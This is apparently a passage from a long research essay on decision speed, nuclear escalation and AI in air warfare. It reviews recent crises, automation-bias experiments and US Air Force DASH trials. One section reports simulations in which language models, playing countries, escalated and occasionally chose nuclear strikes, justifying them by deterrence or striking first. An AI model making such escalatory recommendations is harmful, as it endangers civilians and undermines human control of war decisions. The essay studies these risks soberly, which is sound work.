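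The nuclear danger was indirect, because the bomber was on a conventional mission but a Russian attack on Turkey could have brought in the whole of NATO. President Putin called the shootdown a "stab in the back". Russia sent long-range air-defence missiles to its base in Syria, gave its bombers fighter escorts and cut off military contacts with Turkey. It also banned charter flights and some Turkish imports, but it did not fire on Turkish forces.

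Several things probably prevented escalation. The Russian and Turkish foreign ministers spoke for an hour the next day, and both governments said they would not go to war. NATO backed Turkey's account, while its secretary general appealed for "calm and de-escalation" in a statement reprinted by the Atlantic Council (2015). Within a week, the alliance was planning to discuss ways to reduce such risks, according to the transcript of NATO's *Joint press point* with the Turkish prime minister. Russia also had an easy way to hurt Turkey without fighting it. The loss of military contacts did not lead to a clash, but it would have made a second incident harder to explain. By then, Russia also had more missiles nearby, and their crews had orders to fire on anything that threatened Russian aircraft.

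### Poland and Estonia, September 2025

More than 30 unarmed Russian drones crossed into Poland over about seven hours, starting on the night of 9 September 2025. The forces that responded included Polish F-16s, Dutch F-35s and German Patriot batteries (NATO, 2025). They shot down at most four drones. A missile from a Polish F-16 missed its target and wrecked the roof of a house.

Ten days later, three armed Russian MiG-31 fighters flew through Estonian airspace over the Gulf of Finland. Szymański, Chmielewski and Menkiszak (2025), in *Russian fighter jets in Estonian airspace*, report that they stayed for 12 minutes and went up to 10 km deep. Finnish fighters met them before they crossed the border, Italian F-35s took over inside it, and Swedish jets escorted them towards Kaliningrad, all without anyone firing. Russia had violated Estonian airspace 44 times between 2014 and 2022, but the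 great majority of those incidents lasted less than a minute. It committed no violations in 2023 or 2024, which Szymański and colleagues take as proof that Russian pilots can respect the border when they want to.

Here too the nuclear risk came from who was involved, because a fight between NATO and Russian aircraft would bring the holders of the world's largest nuclear arsenals into conflict, though neither incident threatened those weapons. Poland and Estonia each requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which allows a member that feels threatened to call the allies together. NATO launched Eastern Sentry, a stronger air patrol along its eastern border. Semafor's *NATO chief condemns Russia's 'reckless' incursion into Polish airspace* (2025) reports that Russia's defence ministry said it had not meant to hit anything in Poland. The ministry denied the Estonian violation.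 The Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that even Belarus, Russia's ally, said it had exchanged information about the drones with Poland and Lithuania.

The allies then argued in public about when to shoot. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said at a press conference that commanders decide in real time, using intelligence about an aircraft's intent and armament and the risk it poses to forces, civilians or infrastructure (NATO, 2025). They had judged the MiGs no immediate threat. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, promised to shoot down intruding objects "without discussion". President Trump, asked whether NATO countries should shoot down such aircraft, said yes, according to WTOP's *NATO warns Russia it will use all means to defend against airspace* (2025). Poland's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that his country would fire whether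 an intruder came deliberately or by mistake. When a German reporter suggested that this contradicted Rutte's position, Rutte declined to comment.

In *Taking the Pulse*, Momtaz (2025) asked seven specialists whether NATO should have fired on the MiGs. Bruno Tertrais of the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique said no, because the jets had kept to their course and posed no threat, but he wanted NATO to warn that it would fire next time. Rachel Rizzo of the Atlantic Council said Turkey had made its warning believable in the Su-24 case. Jaanika Merilo, a lecturer at the Estonian Academy of Security Sciences, thought the comparison misleading because Turkey had fired beside a war zone, while NATO was on a peacetime patrol. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, said the risk of escalation is greater when the target has a crew.

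Merilo and Lungescu have the stronger argument about the aircraft over Estonia, because fighters were already alongside the MiGs and could see what they were doing, so waiting added little risk. Tertrais and Rizzo are right that repeated violations can make a threat less credible, but a promise to shoot without discussion is convincing only because it rules out reconsidering, and it would go wrong in the same way as the Turkish rule. Stray drones that entered the Baltic states from Russian airspace in March and May 2026 were Ukrainian or probably Ukrainian. Linas Kojala, who heads a Lithuanian research centre, suggested agreeing on decision chains beforehand and making only the non-military penalties automatic. That seems the best of the proposals, because a government can lift a sanction it imposed by mistake.

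### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May Indian missiles hit what India called terrorist sites in Pakistan. A large air battle followed that night. South Asian Voices, a website of the Stimson Center in Washington, reports that the conflict involved 125 aircraft. India later admitted losing jets but did not say how many, and its chief of defence staff said the air force had needed two days to correct its tactics.

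India then turned to offensive counter-air operations. It attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore, and early on 10 May it fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases. Pakistan struck Indian bases within hours, and a ceasefire began that evening.

One of the bases, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is near the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the Pakistani prime minister, said afterwards that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile heading for the base carried a nuclear warhead. A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, so his account would fit a missile first noticed some 30 to 40 km away. Sanaullah is a politician with an interest in making India look reckless, and Pakistan has released no records. If his account is roughly right, this is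 the shortest time anyone had to make a nuclear judgement in any of these cases.

Pakistan also sent a nuclear signal on the same day. Its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place. Outsiders still don't know whether the announcement was part of preparations, a message to Washington or the result of confusion.

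In an Asia Times commentary, the researcher Saima Afzal attributes the limits on the fighting largely to restraint, backchannel communication and outside mediation. American officials called both capitals, although India denies that anyone mediated. The ceasefire came after Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart. By then both sides could also point to gains from the fighting, which made stopping easier.

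In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It crashed without killing anyone, India admitted the error two days later, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Pakistan would have found the same accident much harder to forgive on the night of 10 May 2025, when the two countries were fighting.

Afzal writes that after the conflict, Indian officials acknowledged a data-driven targeting system that combined live feeds from drones, radars and satellites with 20 years of stored intelligence. The officials reportedly said it was about 94% accurate, but this is a second-hand account of an official claim, and it is unclear what the 94% measures. Without knowing how many of the candidate objects were real targets, nobody can work out how many strikes the system would have misdirected. India also credited its Akashteer air-defence network with stopping Pakistani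 drones.

Other claims go further than the evidence. The South Asian Voices article states, without a source, that the two countries struck cities and military sites "directly using artificial intelligence (AI) targeting". In a second commentary, for Foreign Policy In Focus, Afzal writes, also without a source, that rapid detection sped up alerts in at least one phase of the crisis, but adds that political control remained intact. The public record supports the view that India used software to help find targets, but it does not show that the software made either government decide sooner.

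Indian commanders want to make decisions faster. In June 2025 Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, who heads India's integrated defence staff, said that whoever completed the decision cycle fastest would win future wars.

### Ukrainian attacks on Russia's radars and bombers

The most direct test of Posen's argument about attacks that blind or weaken nuclear forces has come from Ukraine. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that gives early warning of ballistic missiles. Days later they attacked another near Orsk, far to the east.

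Planners in Kyiv chose the time, and the Russian crews had little chance to react to small drones that their radars were not built to detect. Russia's published nuclear policy of 2020 allowed for nuclear use after attacks on sites whose loss would undermine a nuclear response. American officials told reporters they worried Moscow might see the strikes as an attack on its deterrent. Ukrainian officials answered that Russia used the radars to follow Ukrainian operations.

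Outsiders could not distinguish any Russian retaliation from its ordinary bombardment of Ukraine. Russia loosened its stated conditions for nuclear use that November, but mainly in response to the debate over Western long-range missiles. Russian leaders still had other radars and some satellites. They also knew that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a disabled radar was unlikely to mean that a Ukrainian nuclear attack was underway. During a war with the United States, the same damage would be much more likely to suggest a nuclear attack.

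On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers in Operation Spider's Web. Agents had hidden 117 small drones in lorries and driven them close to air bases as far away as Siberia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials put the number at about 20, of which perhaps half were beyond repair. The aircraft hit included Tu-95s, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles.

Ukraine prepared the attack for about 18 months, while Russian defenders had minutes at most to respond. Keith Kellogg, then President Trump's envoy on Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raises the risk because nobody knows how that country will respond. On 4 June, Putin told Trump by phone that Russia would have to answer. Two days later, Russia fired a heavy salvo of missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities, similar to its earlier attacks.

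Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were untouched, which is probably the main reason losing some bombers did not frighten Moscow into escalating further. This fits Horowitz's view that confidence in a second strike keeps governments cautious. Russia was also already waging a full-scale war on Ukraine and had few conventional ways left to escalate.

Spider's Web is evidence about surprise and cheap drones more than about hurried decisions, since the attackers had a year and a half to plan. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) cites it as a case in which AI-assisted drone coordination went from prototype to battlefield within one campaign, but gives no source for this. Ukraine's security service described a narrower use of AI, in which operators flew the drones remotely and some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. On that account, AI helped fly the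 drones to targets that people had chosen long before.

### The interception of Iran's attack on Israel, April 2024

Fast defence can also slow a crisis. On 13 April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in response to an Israeli strike that killed Iranian generals in Damascus. Israeli, American, British, French and Jordanian forces stopped about 99% of them. American aircraft and ships destroyed more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles, according to USIP's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel*.

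During Iran's attack on Israel, air defense crews had only minutes to respond to each ballistic missile, but the drones took hours to arrive, so everyone had warning. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but Israel is widely believed to have them, and a salvo that killed hundreds of people would have put the Israeli government under great pressure to retaliate forcefully.

Israel could choose how to respond. *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War* (Bermant, 2026) quotes President Biden as reportedly telling the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "take the win." Israel waited six days and then made a small attack that it did not publicly claim. The Washington Institute reports that the attack hit air defences protecting Iran's nuclear programme and hurt no civilians. By hitting these defences but leaving the nuclear sites alone, Israel showed Tehran that it could open the way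 to those sites. Iran did not retaliate.

Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses thinks Iran may have counted on its April 2024 attack on Israel to fail. *Chicken Versus Bumper Cars in Conflict Escalation* (Tallis, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In chicken, both sides risk disaster, and the one more willing to accept it wins. In bumper cars, nobody expects serious damage, so an attacker can make a show of force and rely on the defender's interceptors to keep it harmless. Tallis classes the April attack and Iran's June 2025 strike on the American air base at Al Udeid in Qatar as bumper cars, and the roughly 200 ballistic missiles Iran fired at Israel on 1 October 2024 as chicken.

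Others doubt that Iran was holding back in April. Carter and Kagan, in *Iran's Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now*, judge that Iran very likely meant to do significant damage. They note that Ukraine had been stopping about 46% of Russian missiles in large strikes. Iran probably expected Israel to stop more than that, but not more than 90%. CSIS's *The Iran-Israel Air Conflict, One Week In* notes that after Iran's attack on an American base in Iraq in 2020, reports quickly spread that Iran had aimed to miss, although more than 100 service members had suffered brain injuries.

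Carter and Kagan's reading seems more likely, because firing 120 ballistic missiles would be a dangerous way to make a gesture. But the calming effect did not depend on which reading is correct. Almost nothing got through, so Israel could treat even a failed attack as a gesture.

Tallis worries about repeated attacks. A country that stops every missile finds it hard to justify severe punishment, so a weaker rival may attack again for its domestic audience. One missile may then get through and kill many people, or the defender may not realise that the attacker meant no harm. Too many failed attacks could also persuade the defender that its rival is incapable of anything better, which strengthens those who want to retaliate. Tallis sees no good solution. A government that announces it will punish any attack, whatever the damage, limits its own options, but if it stays vague, rivals will test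 what they can get away with.

Bermant raises a different objection, that good air defences embolden the country they protect. In 2012 Israel's Iron Dome stopped enough rockets from Gaza for Israel to avoid a ground offensive. By June 2025 Israel had destroyed Iran's Russian-supplied air defences and trusted its own to limit the retaliation, and Bermant argues that both factors encouraged it to attack Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) also describes air superiority as central to Israel's strategy in that war. Israel's defences intercepted 86% of Iranian missiles during the war, and at least 33 people died.

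The events after April 2024 support Bermant's objection more than Tallis's. Iran attacked again in October, but Tallis himself says that attack was in earnest. The larger escalation came from Israel, the better-defended side, after its earlier counter-air strikes had made an attack easier. An effective defence gave both governments a way to stop in April 2024, but it did not determine what they did over the following year.

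An attacker can also damage the sensors that a missile defence relies on. JINSA (2026) reports that Iranian strikes in the 2026 war degraded the missile-warning network by hitting major radars and their links to interceptor batteries. Leaders whose defences are weakened in this way have less time to decide and more casualties to answer for.

### Whether the pauses mattered

None of the seven cases led to nuclear use, although several involved direct damage to nuclear forces or attacks near their headquarters. This is a fair reason to think that people who fear speed have exaggerated. The opposing view is that restraint came from pauses and messages, which faster systems would take away. Afzal argues that hesitation has often worked as restraint between India and Pakistan. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, makes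 a similar case from two false alarms, in the Soviet Union in 1983 and in Russia in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a threat. In both, officials had time to reassess. The commentary rightly adds that neither episode shows that AI will cause such crises.

It helps to separate the time people had for the shot or the defence from the time governments took to reply.

| Case | Time for the shot or defence | Time before the main reply |
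|---|---|---|
| Su-24, 2015 | 5 minutes of warnings, then 17 seconds | 2 to 4 days |
| Russian radars, 2024 | Little or none for the defenders | No distinct reply |
| Israel and Iran, 2024 | Minutes for missiles, hours for drones | 6 days |
| India and Pakistan, 10 May 2025 | 30 to 45 seconds for one missile, by one account | Hours |
| Russian bombers, 2025 | Minutes at most | 5 days |
| Poland, 2025 | Minutes per drone, over 7 hours | 2 days |
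| Estonia, 2025 | 12 minutes | 4 days |

Crews often had seconds or minutes to decide, while governments usually took days. The cases are therefore reassuring about quick shots followed by slow political decisions, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens when the other side also replies quickly. Only the last day of fighting in South Asia came close to that, and a single day is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

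These incidents also don't show that faster weapons make governments hurry. India waited 11 days to retaliate after a militant attack at Uri in 2016, 12 days after one at Pulwama in 2019 and 15 days after one at Pahalgam in 2025. Its sensors and missiles improved over those nine years, but the wait grew slightly longer, presumably because politics and preparation caused the delay. Faster weapons seem more likely to shorten the time between strikes once fighting has begun.

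Better evidence would establish when leaders made their decisions. If Putin had ruled out a military reprisal against Turkey within an hour of the shootdown, the days that followed made no difference to that decision. If he ordered one and then called it off, as Trump did with Iran in 2019, they mattered a great deal. Historians could ask the same about Netanyahu's six days. They could also compare crises between the same two rivals in which the hotline worked with those in which it failed, including crises that ended quietly.

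Pakistan's records from the morning of 10 May 2025 would be more useful than any of these, because they might show why its officers held back. The officers may have judged the missile to be conventional, or they may have had no plan that required a nuclear decision before it landed. In the first case, a few seconds less or one bad sensor might have changed the outcome. In the second, the missile's speed mattered much less than Sanaullah suggested.

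## Experiments with operators and simulated crises

In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same problem and change one condition, such as the time allowed. A real crisis doesn't allow that comparison, so nobody can know what Pakistan's officers would have done with another minute on the morning of 10 May 2025. Most experiments on military decisions have changed the source of advice, the software or the wording of the instructions. Very few have changed only the time, so the experiments as a whole are better evidence about how people use machines than about the effects of haste.

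### Advice about an unidentified aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using details such as tail shape. They completed five practice rounds with no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft.

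After most answers, participants received advice and could change their answers. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either finished "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. Both the choice of adviser and whether the advice was right were random. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often for a well-tested human analyst than for a well-tested algorithm, but more often for an algorithm still in testing than for an analyst still in training. When an algorithm advised them, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the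 tendency of beginners to overrate what they know.

About half the advice was right, so a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. The participants could also sensibly trust an adviser, because their own answers were little better than guesses. In the practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. A trained air-defence crew might treat the same advice quite differently.

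Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

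Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. Civilians also barely distinguished between a well-tested adviser and one still in testing, while cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested one, as a commander would want operators to do.

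The cadets seemed no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice from the algorithm in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for civilians, and call this algorithm aversion. The cadets' figure probably exaggerates their distrust. It is supposed to cover only rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but it appears to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had no advice to reject. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with an algorithm's advice, which makes about 519 trials, almost the same as the 516 in the comparison.

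Training may explain why wrong advice misled the cadets less often, but the comparison can't establish that. The cadets were volunteers at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and by then had had more chance to use AI tools. Serving officers and enlisted operators, who do much of the work at air-defence consoles, might do better or worse than either group.

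Both experiments probably understate automation bias in one respect, because the adviser was wrong about half the time, whatever participants heard about its testing, and real air-defence software is right far more often. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust software that was usually right. Neither experiment could test errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In air defence, such an error would let an attacker through.

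The experiments also can't isolate the effect of time pressure. In the harder rounds, participants had 7 seconds instead of 10 and could not see one of the identifying features. These rounds always came last, when people might have been tired or more practised. In the nine-country survey, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when an algorithm advised them, and about 4 points more often when a human did. The shorter time limit may explain some of that, and some is surely a sensible response to seeing less of the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to measure the effect of time limits, because they thought earlier research had settled that time pressure increases automation bias.

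Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a real case of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe instead points to a crew under stress that overlooked correct altitude data. The US Navy sponsored research on decisions under stress after 1988. Captain Rogers thought he might lose his ship if he waited too long, and that stress is the hardest thing to reproduce in an online survey, where a participant who waits too long loses a point.

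### Faster plans in the DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. In 2025 it held three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of a battle manager's job, and the Air Force compared the results with what people produced unaided.

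The second trial, in July, came closest to counter-air operations. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes an offensive counter-air scenario in which aircraft entered enemy territory, bombed or shot down targets, and left. Six companies and one Air Force team built software to choose the best available weapon for each target. The targets were already identified, so the trial tested weapon assignment. It could not show whether the software would make crews more or less likely to mistake an airliner for a bomber.

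Officials gave different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the trials, said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. By his account, the software was about 120 times faster overall and 400 times faster per plan. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check and approve a plan, which is the part that matters most for deliberation.

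The results for quality were less impressive. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. A tired reviewer could easily miss such a mistake.

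The number of options is also a problem for reviewers. In one hour, two teams each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or around 300 solutions for each three-minute problem. About 70% of one team's recommendations were valid, although a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and a battle manager who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to check them all. The software also ranked its options, so a manager might look only at the first few. Whether that is safe depends on how often the top-ranked options are wrong, which the published results do not include.

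The third trial, in September, required complete courses of action, such as a plan for an airstrike or for moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that American, British and Canadian operators took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

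| 2025 trial | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Planning about seven times faster with AI | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Error rates similar to people's, with some unworkable plans |
| DASH 3 | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, against 48% for people |

The 97% figure is for the best tool and the 48% figure is the typical human result, so the gap between them is not decisive. Ohlund listed other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their training and put them under stress. One operator had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the people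 forgot or misremembered some of the material. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 48% is also the closest these trials come to measuring how well people plan in a hurry. But the Air Force reported no comparison with crews who had plenty of time for the same problems, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure came from lack of time and how much from unfamiliar weapons.

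Operators found the tools useful despite their faults. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially a sceptic, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and that this had increased her trust in the software. Her increased trust is a reasonable response to a helpful tool, but it could also be the start of automation bias, and only a test with planted errors could distinguish the two.

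The trials do not show what commanders would do with the minutes saved. Ohlund said the number of options would let them carry out several attacks at once. A Canadian participant, Captain Dennis Williams, hoped instead for more time to spend on "the human aspects of warfare". The published scores measure whether plans would work tactically, but not their risk of escalation. A plan to destroy a radar could therefore count as valid even if the radar also gave warning of nuclear attack.

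In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial that combined several AI tools (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way but that early trends again showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Another DASH trial used scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed while operators were working (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Ohlund said that the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are much closer to the judgements that matter for escalation, but the Air Force has published no figures on how well people or machines handled them.

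### War games with human players

In a war game, players act as commanders or governments and respond to each other's moves, so researchers can follow a crisis beyond the first shot. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one in 2020 about a Pacific crisis involving autonomous systems. A game can reveal an unforeseen route to escalation, but not how often real governments would take it, because few experts can spare the days needed to play the same crisis dozens of times.

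The results also depend on how much of the game a computer runs. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Emery, who found that heavily automated war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery suggested that computer models leave out the non-material harms of war, and that people show more restraint when a realistic game makes them feel the weight of a decision. If so, a fast automated game could produce more escalation than a slow game between people even if speed had no effect.

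Lamparth, a co-author of the paper by Rivera and colleagues, has also worked with others to compare national security experts with language models. Such comparisons are necessary before anyone can use models in place of human players. They need to cover the reasons for each move as well as the moves, because a model could match the experts' choices in one crisis and differ in the next.

### Language models in charge of countries

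Language models, AI systems that produce text, can play through a two-week crisis many times at little cost. Rivera and colleagues had them play eight imaginary countries in a day-by day simulation. The countries were loosely based on real ones and named after colours. Some wanted to overturn the existing world order and others to preserve it.

1. Each country's model received a description of all the countries and a history of the crisis so far.
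2. It wrote down its private reasoning in under 250 words.
3. It chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and could also send messages.
4. Another model summarised the consequences, which became part of the next day's instructions.

The researchers tested five models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios. One began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no conflict. In each game, one model played all eight countries.

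Each action carried a fixed number of escalation points, from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. On this scale, 30 peace offers would offset one nuclear strike. The researchers chose these weights, and different ones could change which model looked most dangerous.

All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even in the scenario that began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that was not trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, was the worst. Some models justified their attacks by the need for deterrence or the advantage of striking first. This sounds like Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but the models may just have been repeating a familiar argument from their training data.

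The prompts probably affected the results too. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and gave some of them ambitions that conflicted with their neighbours'. They warn against treating the results as strong evidence of how such models would behave in general.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed how easily a user can change the outcome. They repeated the scenario without an initial conflict on Mistral-7B, a small model, and ran each version ten times. Some versions lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, and others added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

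| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, cutting the average score by only 8%. The countries took about six nuclear actions over the ten games with the original instructions, and none when the instructions told the model to think about de-escalation. Scores still rose over the 14 days in every version, but final scores were about 40% lower with the de-escalation instruction or the lowest temperature than with the original settings.

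Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results do show that the behavior found in earlier studies was not a fixed property of language models. But a government can also use 50 words of instructions to make a model more aggressive instead of calmer, and an opponent would not know which instructions it had used. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

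Average scores can also hide the outcome that matters most. The original version produced 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game. At 60 points each, spread over 14 days, these account for only about a third of a point of the 6.37 daily average. Removing every nuclear strike and changing nothing else would therefore improve the score by about 5%, less than a modest cut in military posturing would. Anyone comparing models for use in a crisis should look at the worst games as well as the average.

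Models also differ greatly from one another. Elbaum and Panter describe work by Jensen and colleagues, who put 400 scenarios to seven models and found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. All of these models are now old, and researchers have since run newer simulations, including Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises in 2026. An escalation rate from GPT-4 is not a reliable guide to how a model released two or three years later will behave.

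The more serious limitation for counter-air operations is that the language models in these games choose national policy, such as whether a country should negotiate or invade, while fire-control software at an air-defence console classifies a radar track and may recommend an interceptor. The games are more relevant to headquarters, where a staff officer might ask a language model for ways to respond to a lost aircraft.

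The games by Rivera and colleagues and by Elbaum and Panter don't test speed either. Each turn is a day, all countries move at the same time, and no player has to act before a missile lands. A model that escalates in these games therefore does so without time pressure.

### An experiment on decision time

A better experiment would put trained air-defence crews in a simulator and randomly assign each crew a decision window of 30 seconds or one, two or four minutes before the last useful moment to fire. Most of their tracks would be ordinary airliners. A few would be attackers, and a few would be harmless aircraft that looked suspicious, perhaps because of a dead transponder or an unusual route.

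Extra time normally brings extra information, so the experimenters would have to separate the effects of the two. They could run three versions of the experiment with the same set of decision windows.

1. The display stops updating after 30 seconds. Crews with longer windows can think and talk, but they learn nothing new.
2. The radar keeps updating. Crews with longer windows get more readings from the same sensor, including any fault it has.
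3. The radar keeps updating, and a civilian controller or a superior answers the telephone after a minute.

If crews made fewer mistakes with longer windows in the first version, thinking time would be valuable in itself. If they improved only in the third version, militaries could gain more from better communications than from slower weapons. Incidents from the past 40 years suggest the latter, but time, training and equipment all varied together in them.

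Half the crews in each version would also have AI software that identified most tracks 30 seconds sooner. The software would be right nearly all the time, as a real system would have to be, but the experimenters would make it misidentify a few tracks with high confidence and miss a few attackers. They would record whether crews used the 30 seconds to check the track, call headquarters or fire earlier. That would address the central disagreement about AI and speed more directly than measuring the software's speed again.

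To study escalation, the experiment would need a second group of players, acting as the government whose aircraft the crew had shot down. They would all see the same facts, limited to what such a government could know at the time, but some would have to reply within ten minutes while others could take two days. The experimenters could then compare how often and how severely players under each deadline retaliated. Real air campaigns can't provide this comparison, because governments with more time usually also have more information and more chances to talk.

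The experiment would have to be large because mistaken shots are rare. Suppose crews fired on 10% of the suspicious but harmless aircraft when they had a short time to decide and 5% when they had a long time. By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 430 of these aircraft in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 1% and 0.5%, it would need about 4,700 in each group. It would need even more because decisions by the same crew tend to resemble each other.

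The first, smaller version is feasible because the DASH trials already bring together battle managers, simulated air operations and researchers who measure human performance. The organisers would have to add aircraft identification to the task, assign the decision windows at random, and count wrong shots as carefully as they now count plans.

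## What AI now does in air operations

None of the tools in the DASH trials was ready for combat, but militaries already use other software at every step from detecting an aircraft to planning a strike. Much of it is rule-based, meaning that engineers wrote its instructions by hand. Machine-learning systems derive patterns from examples. As of late 2026, militaries use them more for finding targets and planning than for firing weapons.

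| Function | What the software decides | What a person can stop | Time to stop it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Which sensor reports belong to one object | A doubtful track, but rarely a single merge | Seconds to minutes | In service; newer AI on test |
| Identification | A proposed label | The label, until launch | Seconds to minutes | Rule-based versions in service |
| Pairing weapons with targets | Which interceptor takes which missile | The shot | Seconds against fast missiles | Rule-based versions in service; AI on test |
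| Planning strikes | Which objects to propose as targets, and how to hit them | Any proposed target | Not published | In service |
| Flying armed aircraft | Route and manoeuvres | The release of a weapon | Not published | Flight and firing tests |

### Aegis, Patriot and rules written in advance

The Aegis system on American warships could fire without an order for each shot long before armed forces had machine learning. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In manual mode, the crew runs each engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer works out how to hit the target and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the steps, but a person must still act before launch. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets conditions the captain has approved, unless someone intervenes. The crew also has a switch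 that blocks every launch.

An officer supervising Auto-Special may have only a few seconds to object between the computer's choice of target and the launch, but the captain can set the conditions hours earlier, without that pressure.

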